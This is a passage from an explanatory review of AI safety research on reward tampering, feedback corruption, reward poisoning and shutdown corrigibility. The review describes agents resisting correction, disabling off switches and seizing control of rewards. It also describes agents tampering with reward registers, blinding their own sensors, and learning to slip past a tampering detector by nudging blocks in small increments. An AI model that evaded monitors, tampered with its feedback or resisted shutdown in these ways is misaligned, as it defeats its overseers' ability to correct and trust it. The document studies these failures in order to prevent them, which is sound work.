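### Do the results match the theory?

The regret bound for quantilisation doesn't apply to this grid because it assumes that high rewards are common. It allows at most five of the 25 tiles to be worth less than 0.2, but in the experiment at least 20 are. If the assumption had held, the bound would have guaranteed a true reward of at least 0.64 at the best threshold with one corrupt tile. Only the agents in the world with four goals reached that level.

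The simple quantilising agent's average reward can still be predicted from its definition. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so the agent should choose among the same tiles at each threshold: the goals and the corrupt tile. With one goal, it should pick the goal half the time and earn 0.45 on average. It should earn 0.60 with two goals and 0.72 with four. Everitt and colleagues don't make this comparison, so the figures here are newly calculated from their published averages.

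The prediction holds up for two and four goals. With two goals, the averages imply that 34, 31 and 44 runs ended on the corrupt tile in three batches of 100 runs, and the definition predicts about 33. With four goals, the implied counts are 18, 26 and 15, and the prediction is 20. The 44 is a little high, but one such result in six batches is not surprising.

The prediction fails for one goal. The agents should have earned a reward of 0.45 at every threshold, but they earned 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05. The share of runs that ended on the corrupt tile should have stayed at 50%, but it rose from 46% to 81% to 93% as the threshold increased. In the other runs, the agent averaged about 0.7 per step, though staying on the goal should have earned it 0.9.

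Both odd results would make sense if the single goal did not give its reward of 0.9 every time. The software lets users set how often a goal gives its reward. If the goal averaged 0.7, an agent with a threshold of 0.8 would usually exclude it and be left with the corrupt tile. This explains the result at 0.8 fairly well but the result at 0.5 less well, since 0.7 is above that threshold. The cause remains uncertain, and the one-goal results are weak evidence for or against quantilisation.

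The grid shows that the relevant number is the share of corrupt tiles among those that look attractive, not among all tiles. Only 4% of all tiles are corrupt, but when there is one goal, the corrupt tile makes up half of the tiles that look attractive.

Researchers later tested related methods. Carey tested quantilisers built from human demonstrations in altered versions of three standard tasks, Mountain Car, Hopper and Video Pinball. According to the code's description on Ecosyste.ms, the quantilisers earned more true reward than imitation or ordinary reinforcement learning. Mancuso and colleagues found that their algorithm, which discards states whose rewards stand out from their neighbours', learned the best policy in two simple gridworlds.

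### The boat and the tomatoes

DeepMind's gridworld suite has two worlds in which the reward itself has a loophole. Leike and colleagues modelled one of them, the boat race, on CoastRunners. The agent steers a boat around a small track and gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile clockwise. The hidden score counts clockwise progress and subtracts counterclockwise movement.

An agent can collect 3 points every second step by moving off an arrow tile and back onto it, without making progress around the course. This earns the same visible reward as sailing laps. The loophole in CoastRunners earned more than racing did, but here an equal reward is enough to create a problem, because the agent gains nothing extra by completing laps.

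In the other world the agent waters tomatoes by walking over them. At each step every watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out, and the agent's reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. The agent can also put a bucket over its head, in which case it sees no dry tomatoes and so gets the maximum reward. The hidden score counts the tomatoes that really are watered. If the agent spends a whole 100-step episode under the bucket, a tomato that was watered at the start has about a 5% chance of still being watered at the end.

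The bucket is a small version of Ring and Orseau's delusion box. The reward rule for the tomatoes, unlike the one for the arrow tiles, would work if the agent could see accurately.

Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow and A2C, the same two agents as in the off-switch world, where only A2C had failed. In these two worlds, both agents earned high visible reward but did poorly on the hidden score. They moved back and forth over the arrows instead of racing, and wore the bucket instead of watering the tomatoes.

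Leike and colleagues raise the objection that the test is unfair, because nothing in the agent's experience distinguishes a bucket that hides dry tomatoes from a clever sprinkler that waters all of them at once. The mirrored world has the same problem. The researchers answer that the agent should interpret what people meant charitably, which requires information besides the reward. One of their suggestions is to ask people about hypothetical situations, so that the agent could learn that the bucket is bad without wearing it. But they warn that a learned reward can still have loopholes wherever people have given too little feedback.

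### A world without a reward channel

In these gridworlds, only one part of the world can corrupt the reward, and the program delivers the reward through a channel that the agent can't tamper with. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue that real feedback has no such protected channel. Their example is a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. Because the user is part of the world the assistant acts on, the assistant could get the user hooked on addictive games, which would make the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy and so raise the ratings.

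In REALab, a platform that DeepMind built for three-dimensional simulated worlds, all feedback to the agent passes through *registers*, which are ordinary objects in the room. The main kind consists of two blocks, a base and an offset block, and the agent reads the distance between them along one axis as its feedback. The agent can push or throw either block, and so change the feedback it receives.

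Suppose the base stands at position 0 and the true reward is 1, so the program puts the offset block at position 1. If the agent pushes the offset block to 5, it reads a reward of 5, but the program puts the block back at the next step. If it pushes the base to −5 instead, it reads 6. The program always positions the offset block relative to where the base originally stood, so every reading for the rest of the episode is also too high by 5.

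The theory behind this is a *corrupt feedback MDP*, an extension of the 2017 model. The agent may send a query along with each action, and it receives

$$\tilde D_{t+1} = c\big(S_{t+1},\,K_t,\,D_{t+1}\big),$$

where K is the query, D is the honest answer, S is the new state of the world and c is the corruption function. The positions of the blocks are part of the state, so the agent can corrupt its feedback by changing the state. Kumar and colleagues also separate two jobs that a reward usually does at once. The true reward scores the agent and stays out of its reach. The feedback trains the agent, and its designers may choose any kind they like, including demonstrations or answers to questions.

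That freedom lets researchers test whether a different kind of feedback removes the motive to push the blocks. Kumar and colleagues describe REALab as a unit test, a quick check to run on an agent design before using it where real tampering is possible.

### Asking about one action and taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used REALab to test a design that combines approval feedback with a decoupled way of collecting it.

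One approach is to replace reward with *approval*. A supervisor rates how good an action is in the current state, taking its long-term consequences into account, so the agent needs no foresight of its own. It takes the action with the highest expected approval, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. Researchers call this *myopic* optimisation.

Approval alone doesn't prevent tampering. Suppose the agent can work, which has an approval of 1, or push a block, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the register's reading. The register reads 1 after the agent works and 10 after it pushes the block, so the agent will learn to push.

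The other idea is to have the agent draw two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and it learns only about the action it asked about. Suppose it currently works half the time and pushes the block half the time. A query about working then returns 1 or 11, depending on whether the agent pushed the block, and averages 6. A query about pushing returns 0 or 10 and averages 5. Pushing still inflates the readings, but it inflates both averages equally, so working correctly comes out ahead by 1.

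The 2017 version of decoupled feedback gave the agent readings about randomly chosen states. Here the queries are about the agent's current state, so the feedback covers situations the agent actually meets. A person could instead approve every action before the agent carries it out. That would give much the same protection, since an action can't corrupt a rating that has already arrived, but the agent would have to wait for each rating, which it doesn't have to do with independent queries.

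Uesato and colleagues prove that this works if the corruption adds the same amount to the answer whatever the query was. For a policy gradient method, the expected change to the policy is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]
=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

Here k is the action in the query, δ is the supervisor's approval, c is the amount added in the next state s′, and the gradient term is the direction that makes k more likely. The corruption forms a separate product because it depends on the action taken, which is independent of k. The last factor in that product is always zero because probabilities sum to 1, so any increase for one action is offset by decreases for the others. The corruption term therefore vanishes, leaving only the uncorrupted approval.

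The Q-learning version needs an extra correction for unequal updating. An agent most often queries the action it currently favours, so that action's table entry changes fastest. If that action is tampering, all the readings are inflated, but the entry for tampering reflects the inflation sooner than the others do. Uesato and colleagues found that without the correction, the algorithm can settle on tampering even though its queries are independent. They proved that the corrected version learns the right ranking of actions.

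### What happened in the apple room

In the main test, an agent moves around a large room and collects small apples worth 1 each. Standing on a sensor unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. An episode counts as tampering if the observed and true feedback ever differ by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
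|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, uncorrected | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Agent with a protected reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

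The last row shows the ideal case, an agent that gets its true reward directly. It gains nothing from moving blocks, so its 6% tampering rate presumably comes from bumping into them by accident. The agent trained with decoupled approval and policy gradients tampered no more often.

Decoupling explains only part of the fall in tampering from 78% to 6%. Most of the fall came when the agents switched to approval and stopped planning ahead. Among agents that differ only in their queries, decoupling cut tampering from 18% to 6% and from 26% to 12%. It hardly changed the return for policy gradients. The averages come from just two training runs per agent, although Uesato and colleagues report that most of these differed little.

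An approval agent without decoupling collected apples until it came across a register, threw the block to get a high reading, and went back to collecting apples. It did not seek out registers, because a myopic agent has no reason to set up a future chance to tamper. Approval alone might be enough to prevent tampering if every chance to tamper lay far from the agent's normal route. Uesato and colleagues doubt that this condition will reliably hold in practice, where a single high-level action such as "send this message" could set off a long chain of events that ends in tampering.

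Of these results, I expect designers to encounter the failed detector first. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tampering, and it caught every episode when tested on an agent that had never trained against it. They then penalised the agent whenever the network detected signs of tampering, and ended the episode if the estimated probability of tampering went above 50%. The agent eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and nudge each one a little at a time, which got it past the detector in 46% of episodes. Someone who checked only midway through training might have concluded that the penalty had worked.

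### What decoupled approval takes for granted

The supervisor in these experiments was another neural network, which Uesato and colleagues had trained beforehand on the true rewards. It rated each action by its long-run value, and the agents consulted it for about 100 million steps. No person could answer that many questions, and some would be hard for people because they require judging what would have followed from actions the agent never took. The experiment therefore tests whether the agent has a motive to corrupt good advice, but not whether anyone can supply that advice.

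The network did not account for tampering, so it never gave an action a lower rating for disturbing a register. The method did not require a supervisor who could recognise every form of tampering.

The assumption about corruption is more worrying. Pushing the base block comes close to satisfying it, since this shifts all later readings by the same amount, but Uesato and colleagues say that even REALab doesn't satisfy it exactly. They also describe *self-aggrandising* actions, which break it. For example, an assistant that persuades its user that persuasion is good raises the ratings for queries about persuasion but not for other queries, so asking about a different action no longer cancels the error. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method still works if the agent initially tries such actions only rarely, but they don't prove it.

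### Short-sighted agents with far-sighted supervisors

*MONA* (2025), also from DeepMind, builds on the half of this design that did most of the work in the apple room. The name stands for *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. At each step the agent maximises the sum

$$r^I + r^A,$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent ignores the rewards of later steps. Whatever foresight it shows comes from the overseer.

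Suppose a robot can spend one step covering a camera, for no reward, and then collect a false reward of 10 on the next step. Honest work earns 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, an ordinary agent values covering the camera at 9 or more because it counts later rewards. A MONA agent gets 0 for that step plus whatever approval the overseer gives. An overseer who sees no good reason to cover a camera will give none, even without understanding the robot's plan, so the agent works.

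The paper includes a gridworld much like this one, in which a camera monitors an agent pushing boxes into a hole. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera to collect extra reward, while the MONA agent did the task as intended.

MONA does not use independent queries, so it has the same weakness as the plain approval agents in REALab. If a single action corrupts the reward and immediately increases the reward the agent receives, the agent will learn to take it. *MONA* accepts this weakness because it considers single-step cheating easier to deal with than cheating spread over many steps. The agent also misses good plans whose early steps the overseer fails to appreciate, since a myopic agent treats those steps the same as wasted ones.

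## Later theory of reward tampering

In the 2017 model, an agent can't change how its rewards are corrupted, always knows which state it is in, and has finitely many states to visit. Everitt and colleagues ended their paper by asking what happens without these simplifications. REALab's movable blocks later let researchers test agents that can change their own feedback. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) developed a theory of such agents and also covered false information about the state. Infinite state spaces came up in separate research on outsiders who falsify an agent's rewards.

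### The reward function and its inputs

In practice, a reward is usually a number that a program, the reward function, computes from information about the world. An agent can interfere with this process at two points. In *reward function tampering*, it changes the program or the feedback that people use to train it. For example, an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer might write an update that sets its reward to the maximum. In *input tampering*, the agent gives the program false information. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have reached its destination.

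By these definitions, using the bucket in the tomato world is input tampering, but the boat circling in the lagoon isn't tampering, because its reward function rewards the wrong thing. The 2021 theory excludes the boat by design, although the 2017 model covered it. It is also about whether an agent has any reason to tamper, rather than how much true reward the agent loses.

### Reading incentives from a diagram

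To answer this, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues draw *causal influence diagrams*. In these graphs, squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the rewards it wants, and circles are everything else. An arrow from one node to another means that the first may affect the second. (A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.)

A small diagram has one square, the agent's action now. Two circles show the state of the world at the next step and the reward function in force at that step. The diamond is the reward the agent then receives. There are two paths from the action to the reward:

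$$\text{action}\to\text{state}\to\text{reward},\qquad \text{action}\to\text{reward function}\to\text{reward}.$$

The designers want the agent to earn its reward through the state, by doing the task. The agent can tamper if it can also increase its reward by changing the reward function.

An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. It can therefore have such a goal for a circle only if the circle lies on a path from one of its decisions to a reward. Such a path does not guarantee that the agent has the goal, because an arrow shows only that an effect may exist. A diagram can therefore prove that an agent has no reason to tamper, but not that it has one.

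If every path from a circle to a reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only possible reason to influence the circle is to learn more from it.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

An ordinary agent scores each future state with the reward function that will be in force at that time. If Θ_t is the reward function at time t, an agent planning at time k maximises the expected value of

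$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t).$$

The agent can increase this sum by changing Θ_t. Nayebi (2025) uses this weakness in an impossibility proof in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. The proof concerns worlds with an off switch, catastrophes that earn reward, and a way for the agent to replace all its later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward. Nayebi proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria for corrigibility in every such world.

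The remedy, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues trace to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007, is to score every future state with the present reward function:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

A later change to the reward function no longer affects the score directly, but it still affects what the agent will do, and so which states it will reach. An agent that accounts for this has a reason to protect its present reward function, even from its designers. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that ignores this effect and plans at each step as if it will use its present reward function to choose all its later actions. They took the idea from Orseau and Armstrong, whose safely interruptible agents ignore future interruptions in the same way.

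Their running example is a gridworld in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there and no rocks, but the reward function starts out the wrong way round, with +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects it. The agent can also step on two tiles that flip the signs itself. With one rock and one diamond on the board, the best policies would end up with these rewards per step:

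| Agent | Behaviour | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Sets both signs to +1, collects both | 2 | 0 |
| Present function, allows for changes | Avoids the user, collects the rock | 1 | −1 |
| Present function, ignores changes | Passes the user, collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent in the last row does the right thing only because the user happens to stand on its route. It has no reason to avoid the user or seek the user out, so I would expect it to collect the rock if the user stood in a far corner.

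Neither version tampers to get a higher score if certain assumptions hold. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read it, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The reward function must also score only the state of the world, not future reward functions. For the agent that allows for changes, reward functions must also carry no information about what will happen in the world. Otherwise, that agent might alter its own reward function just to learn from the user's reaction.

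Designers have to choose between an agent that protects its reward function from accidents and one that lets people correct it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest that some forms of Sarsa may naturally allow for changes, while Q-learning may naturally ignore them.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

This choice goes back to *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), which appeared a year before the work on corrupt rewards. In it, Everitt, Filan and colleagues modelled an agent that can replace its own goal at any step. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens.

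Suppose that good play earns 0.5 per step, careless play earns 0.1, γ is 0.9, and typing the command costs no time. Whether the agent types it depends on how it calculates the value of its future:

| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects its later play to be | Value if it rewrites its goal | Value if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new goal | Irrelevant | 10 | 5 |
| Ignorant | The present goal | Good | 5 | 5 |
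| Realistic | The present goal | Careless after a rewrite | 1.4 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal and may then care only about surviving to enjoy the result. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in its goal, so it might rewrite it by accident. The realistic agent predicts that if it rewrote its goal, its future self would have no reason to win at chess and would lose, so it leaves its goal alone.

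Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions according to its original goal. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent won't change its goal if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. The 2016 theorem doesn't need that condition, so it holds however the agent breaks ties. It also qualifies Omohundro's argument that advanced agents will protect their goals, since only the realistic agent has a reason to protect its goal.

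The theorem does not cover tampering with inputs. A realistic agent would keep its goal of winning at chess, but it might alter the chess program to report wins. It would also resist its designers if they tried to correct a badly chosen goal. If exploring reduces its reward, it might remove its own tendency to explore.

In 2016, an agent's failure to foresee the effects of changing itself seemed like a defect, because the agent might damage itself. The 2021 paper makes use of the resulting indifference, because an agent that doesn't care about changes to its reward function will let people make them.

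### Learning what people want without steering the answer

An agent that ignores changes to its reward function can't prepare for them. If people are still working out what they want, it would be better for the agent to expect and welcome corrections. But an agent that learns its reward function from people may influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) mentions an algorithm that earns reward when a user types the right password, and so has a motive to tell the user the password. The paper calls a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the agent cannot manipulate it in this way.

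Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe two ways to build an agent that has no incentive to tamper with human feedback. A *direct learning* agent, such as one that uses CIRL, tries to maximise the intended reward and treats whatever people tell it as evidence of what that reward is. False evidence wouldn't change what people want, so the agent gains nothing by creating it. However, the designers have to specify how people's words and actions relate to their wishes, and the agent can't check that specification against data because it never observes the intended reward. The 2017 paper found the same weakness in agents that treat reward as evidence.

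The alternative is to ask what reward function people would have given the agent if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. In the gridworld, that policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the user would have asked for diamonds, so it collects them. Nothing the agent does now can change what would have happened under the harmless policy. But the agent might ignore a real correction that people would not have made under that policy.

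Agents of both kinds still want information, and they may get it by unwelcome means, such as interrogating the user by force.

### When the reward function gets false information

To study input tampering, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues changed the gridworld so that the agent and its reward function see only four nearby tiles. The agent can step on a special tile to add a fake diamond to this view, as if taping a picture to its camera. It gets the most reward by filling the view with four fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

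A reward function that depends on everything the agent has seen and done could prevent this. In the gridworld, it could give reward only if the agent takes one step up, walks right and stops. Such a reward function exists for any task that some fixed policy can reliably do. But designers who already know the right policy can program it directly, so this proves that a solution is possible without providing a practical one.

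Hibbard's more useful proposal is for the reward function to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest camera image. To plan well, the agent has to predict what it will see later, including what it would see if it removed the fake pictures, so it has a reason to keep track of where the real diamonds are. If the reward function counts the diamonds the agent believes are in the goal area, taping pictures to the camera earns no reward.

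This works only if the reward function can read the agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent represents 90% confidence that a diamond is in place as (0.9, 0.1), and after further training represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the old format would reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may try to stop its model of the world from changing. As before, the designers can avoid this by making the agent ignore such changes when it plans.

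The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal its progress on the task. If nothing the agent could see depends on whether the diamonds are real, it has no reason to form a belief about whether they are.

The 2021 theory keeps the 2017 distinction between intended and observed reward, and the idea of learning from feedback about situations the agent is not in. It adds the possibility that the agent's actions change both the reward function and the information the agent receives, and it adds conditions under which the agent has no motive to make such changes. It provides no bound on regret and no method for writing a good reward function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues leave the task of turning the designs into practical algorithms to later work.

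### The argument that advanced agents will intervene

Hutter, who worked on both the 2017 and the 2021 papers, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion with Cohen and Osborne in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They argue that an advanced agent that learns its goal from rewards will probably try to take control of those rewards. They imagine a box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

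The agent might explain its rewards by the number on the box or by the number the camera sees. Both explanations predict the same rewards until something comes between the box and the camera. The agent can test them by holding a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Its reward will be 1, which refutes the first explanation. No observation can refute the second, because it is true of every reward the agent receives.

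The second explanation can be worth testing even if the agent thinks it is unlikely. Suppose ordinary work earns 0.6 per step and γ is 0.9, so continuing to work is worth 6. If the camera determines the reward, holding up the paper from now on is worth 10. If the box determines it, the agent loses one step's reward and goes back to work, which is worth 5.4. The test is worthwhile if the agent gives the camera explanation a probability above 13%.

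The argument goes on to say that an agent that controls its reward would want to keep control, and that the safest way is to remove anyone who might interfere. It has six assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
- It understands the costs and benefits of experiments and acts on them rationally.
- It isn't strongly biased against the camera explanation from the start.
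- Testing the two explanations is cheap.
- If the agent has enough possible actions and no theoretical argument rules out a way to take control, such a way probably exists.
- A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat weaker opponents at any game it is possible to win.

In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen responds to critics who say that agents trained with reward need not want reward. They argue that training strengthens whatever behaviour came before the reward, so an agent rewarded for winning at chess may come to want to win at chess rather than to get reward. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must work out what produces the score and then pursue that, and Cohen expects it to apply the same method elsewhere.

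I think this shows that a versatile agent must understand where its reward comes from. It doesn't show that the agent will care about the reward itself once it does something other than play games. Even an agent with a different goal, though, might want to control its reward to stop further training from changing that goal.

The essay estimates at least a 39% chance that such agents would cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe, because its deliberately generous odds of survival add up to 61%. Of those 61 points, 48 come from laws and other human efforts to stop dangerous agents, and only 10 come from the chance that at least one of the six assumptions fails for every such agent. These are one researcher's guesses, and a reader who doubts a single assumption could reach a very different total.

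Cohen does not apply the criticism to myopic agents, such as those trained with decoupled approval, or to agents that stay very close to imitating people. The 2021 designs try to avoid the ambiguity by giving the agent a reward function it can apply to imagined futures, so that it doesn't have to guess what a reward means. I think this helps only if people can supply a function that reads the agent's beliefs correctly. If the agent has to learn that function from rewards, it again faces two explanations of what a reward means.

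### Filling in a corrupted reward

Two further results are statistical and do not depend on the agent's motives. Mancuso and colleagues' method for detecting "spiky" corruption keeps the 2017 model, with its finite set of states and fixed corruption. They assume that true rewards change smoothly, which also limits what the true reward can be in a state the method has found to be corrupt.

In the grid, a corner tile shows a reward of 11, and the tiles beside it show 7 and 6. Neighbouring tiles can differ by at most 1, so the corner's true reward must be between 6 and 7. The algorithm replaces the false reading with the lower limit, 6, so that the agent never overrates a corrupt tile. In this case, 6 is also the true reward.

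In two small gridworlds, Mancuso and colleagues found that an ordinary agent collected a true reward of 48, while an agent with corrected rewards collected 64, the same as an agent that saw the true rewards. The agent with corrected rewards needed about twice as many training episodes. The correction also worked in a world where the best route passes through a corrupt tile, a case their proof doesn't cover.

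### An attacker with a budget

In *reward poisoning*, somebody outside the agent changes its rewards during training to make it learn a particular policy. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, work out when such an attack can succeed cheaply. Their attacker knows the environment, sees every action, and can replace each reward r with a false one r̂. The cost of the attack is the total size of the changes,

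$$\sum |r-\hat r|.$$

An attack counts as cheap if this total grows more slowly than the number of training episodes.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 0.8 for carrying a heavy box and 0.4 for a light one, and the attacker wants it to carry light boxes. The attacker can report 0.3 whenever the robot carries a heavy box, a change of 0.5 each time, and leave the reward for light boxes alone. A robot that keeps a separate reward estimate for each kind of box will soon carry heavy boxes only rarely. If it carries a heavy box in 1,000 of a million rounds, the attacker changes the rewards by a total of only 500.

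Now suppose the robot assumes that the reward is proportional to weight, and that heavy boxes weigh twice as much as light ones. Every unaltered reward of 0.4 for a light box is then evidence that a heavy one is worth 0.8. To keep the robot away from heavy boxes, the attacker has to falsify the rewards for light boxes too, and the total amount of falsification grows with every round.

This is a simple case of a *linear MDP*, in which rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give an exact test for linear MDPs. The attacker looks for false reward weights, within a fixed size limit, that leave the rewards for the desired actions unchanged and make those actions look better than all others by the largest possible margin. An attack that needs little tampering exists exactly when this margin is positive. In the example with proportional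 rewards, the margin is 0.4 minus 0.8, or −0.4.

The test extends to continuous state spaces, because an agent that knows the features can generalise to states it has never visited. This is progress on the 2017 question about infinite worlds, but it addresses a different problem, so the majority rule for cross-checking rewards and the quantilising agent do not automatically extend to those worlds. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues warn that the guarantee applies to the linear model and may not hold for a real environment that the model only approximates.

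An environment that resists attackers can still contain the house robot's shower. An attacker chooses each false reward in response to what the agent does, to steer it toward a target policy, and faces a limit on the total corruption. The shower has no target policy and no such limit, and the robot seeks it out because the reading there is high. If the reading is 1 and the true reward is 0, a robot that stays for a million steps receives a million units of false reward from this one faulty state. That is as much corruption as an attacker would cause by falsifying every reward as far as possible.

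## Later theory of corrigibility and shutdown

Removing an agent's reasons to tamper with its reward may not remove its reasons to avoid shutdown, and an agent with no reason to avoid shutdown may still let its off switch break. In 2015, a year before the interruptibility proofs, Soares and colleagues listed what designers should want from an agent with a shutdown button. Safe interruptibility satisfies part of that list, and much of the later work on corrigibility is an attempt to satisfy the rest.

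### Five requirements for a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues start with a utility function for the agent's task, which its programmers wrote as a first attempt and don't fully trust. They look for a way to extend it so that the agent meets five requirements:

| Requirement | Do Orseau and Armstrong's agents meet it? |
|---|---|
| Shuts down when someone presses the button | Yes, with a probability that rises to 1 |
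| Has no incentive to prevent a press | Yes, in the limit |
| Has no incentive to cause a press | Yes, in the limit |
| Builds other machines only if they obey the button too | No |
| Otherwise pursues its task | Yes, in the limit |

Even the "yes" in the first row needs a qualification. Soares and colleagues want an agent that chooses to shut down, whereas a safely interruptible agent shuts down because the override replaces its choice. Their informal definition of corrigibility also requires the agent to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report it, and a safely interruptible agent has no incentive to do either.

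A simple reward for shutting down won't meet the listed requirements. Suppose the warehouse robot expects a reward of 10 from continuing to work. If the reward for shutdown is 4, the robot gains by keeping people away from the button. If it is 15, the robot gains by getting someone to press the button, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might deliberately do harm to provoke them. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the reward the robot expects from continuing changes, so indifference methods keep adjusting the shutdown reward to match.

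It is also unclear how much of its resources an agent should devote to keeping its shutdown button working. If preserving the button took priority over everything else, the agent might use up its resources repeatedly checking that the button still worked.

### A robot that isn't sure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the robot a reason to defer to the human. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility but doesn't know exactly what that utility is. It can take an action immediately without consulting the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which has a utility of 0. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

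Suppose the warehouse robot is considering whether to move a stack of crates. It gives a probability of 0.6 to this being worth 10 to the operator, and 0.4 to its being worth −10, perhaps because someone is working behind the stack. The operator knows which is true. The robot's options are then worth

$$\text{act: } 0.6\times10-0.4\times10=2,\qquad \text{wait: } 0.6\times10+0.4\times0=6,\qquad \text{switch off: } 0.$$

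The robot waits because the human will stop it only when stopping is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This requires the human's choice to depend on what the action is worth. If the switch went off at random, waiting would be worth between 0 and 2, which is less than the value of acting.

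But the operator can make mistakes. If the operator chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting only if e is below 0.4. In this example, the robot defers exactly when it thinks the operator is less likely to be wrong than its own best guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

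For a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they express the advantage of waiting as

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(\text{correction}).$$

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′ measures how sharply that probability rises with U. A correction is a human choice that goes against the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss such corrections would cause if they were random, and the first is the gain from the fact that they are not random.

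Designers can't simply make the robot extremely uncertain. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the human does best when the robot's uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from. Their model also assumes that the robot can learn about an action's value only from the human's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

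Later versions of the off-switch game relax the assumptions about people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which Everitt and Hutter co-wrote, covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch when the human is boundedly rational.

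### Carey's objection

The argument depends on the designers getting the robot's beliefs right. Suppose they overlook the possibility that someone is working behind the crates, so the robot's prior assigns zero probability to harm. The robot then expects a value of 10 from acting and 9.9 from waiting for an operator who errs 1% of the time, so it bypasses the operator. If the operator tries to stop it, the robot assumes the operator is making a mistake.

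In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey describes a similar failure caused by a programming error rather than a wrong prior. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In one robot out of ten, a sign error turns the −50 into 54. A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human says, because it believes the worst outcome is 2. The robot is faulty and the action is harmful in 5% of cases, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. The other 95% of cases add at most 1.9, so people would be better off without the robot.

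A shutdown button that the robot can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the human can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that disobeys, for an expected gain of 0.9. But the losses return if a faulty robot can take a route that avoids the button.

Carey says that other errors, including a wrong prior, can cause the same problem, and that a shutdown button exists for cases where the designers have made such a mistake. Shutdown should therefore depend on something small enough for people to verify, not on a correct account of everything people might value. Orseau and Armstrong's override is closer to this because it works whatever the robot believes about the operator's wishes.

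Soares and colleagues had raised the problem before the off-switch game existed. They imagine a system that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain how. It would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist people who wanted to stop it from drugging them.

### Defining human control

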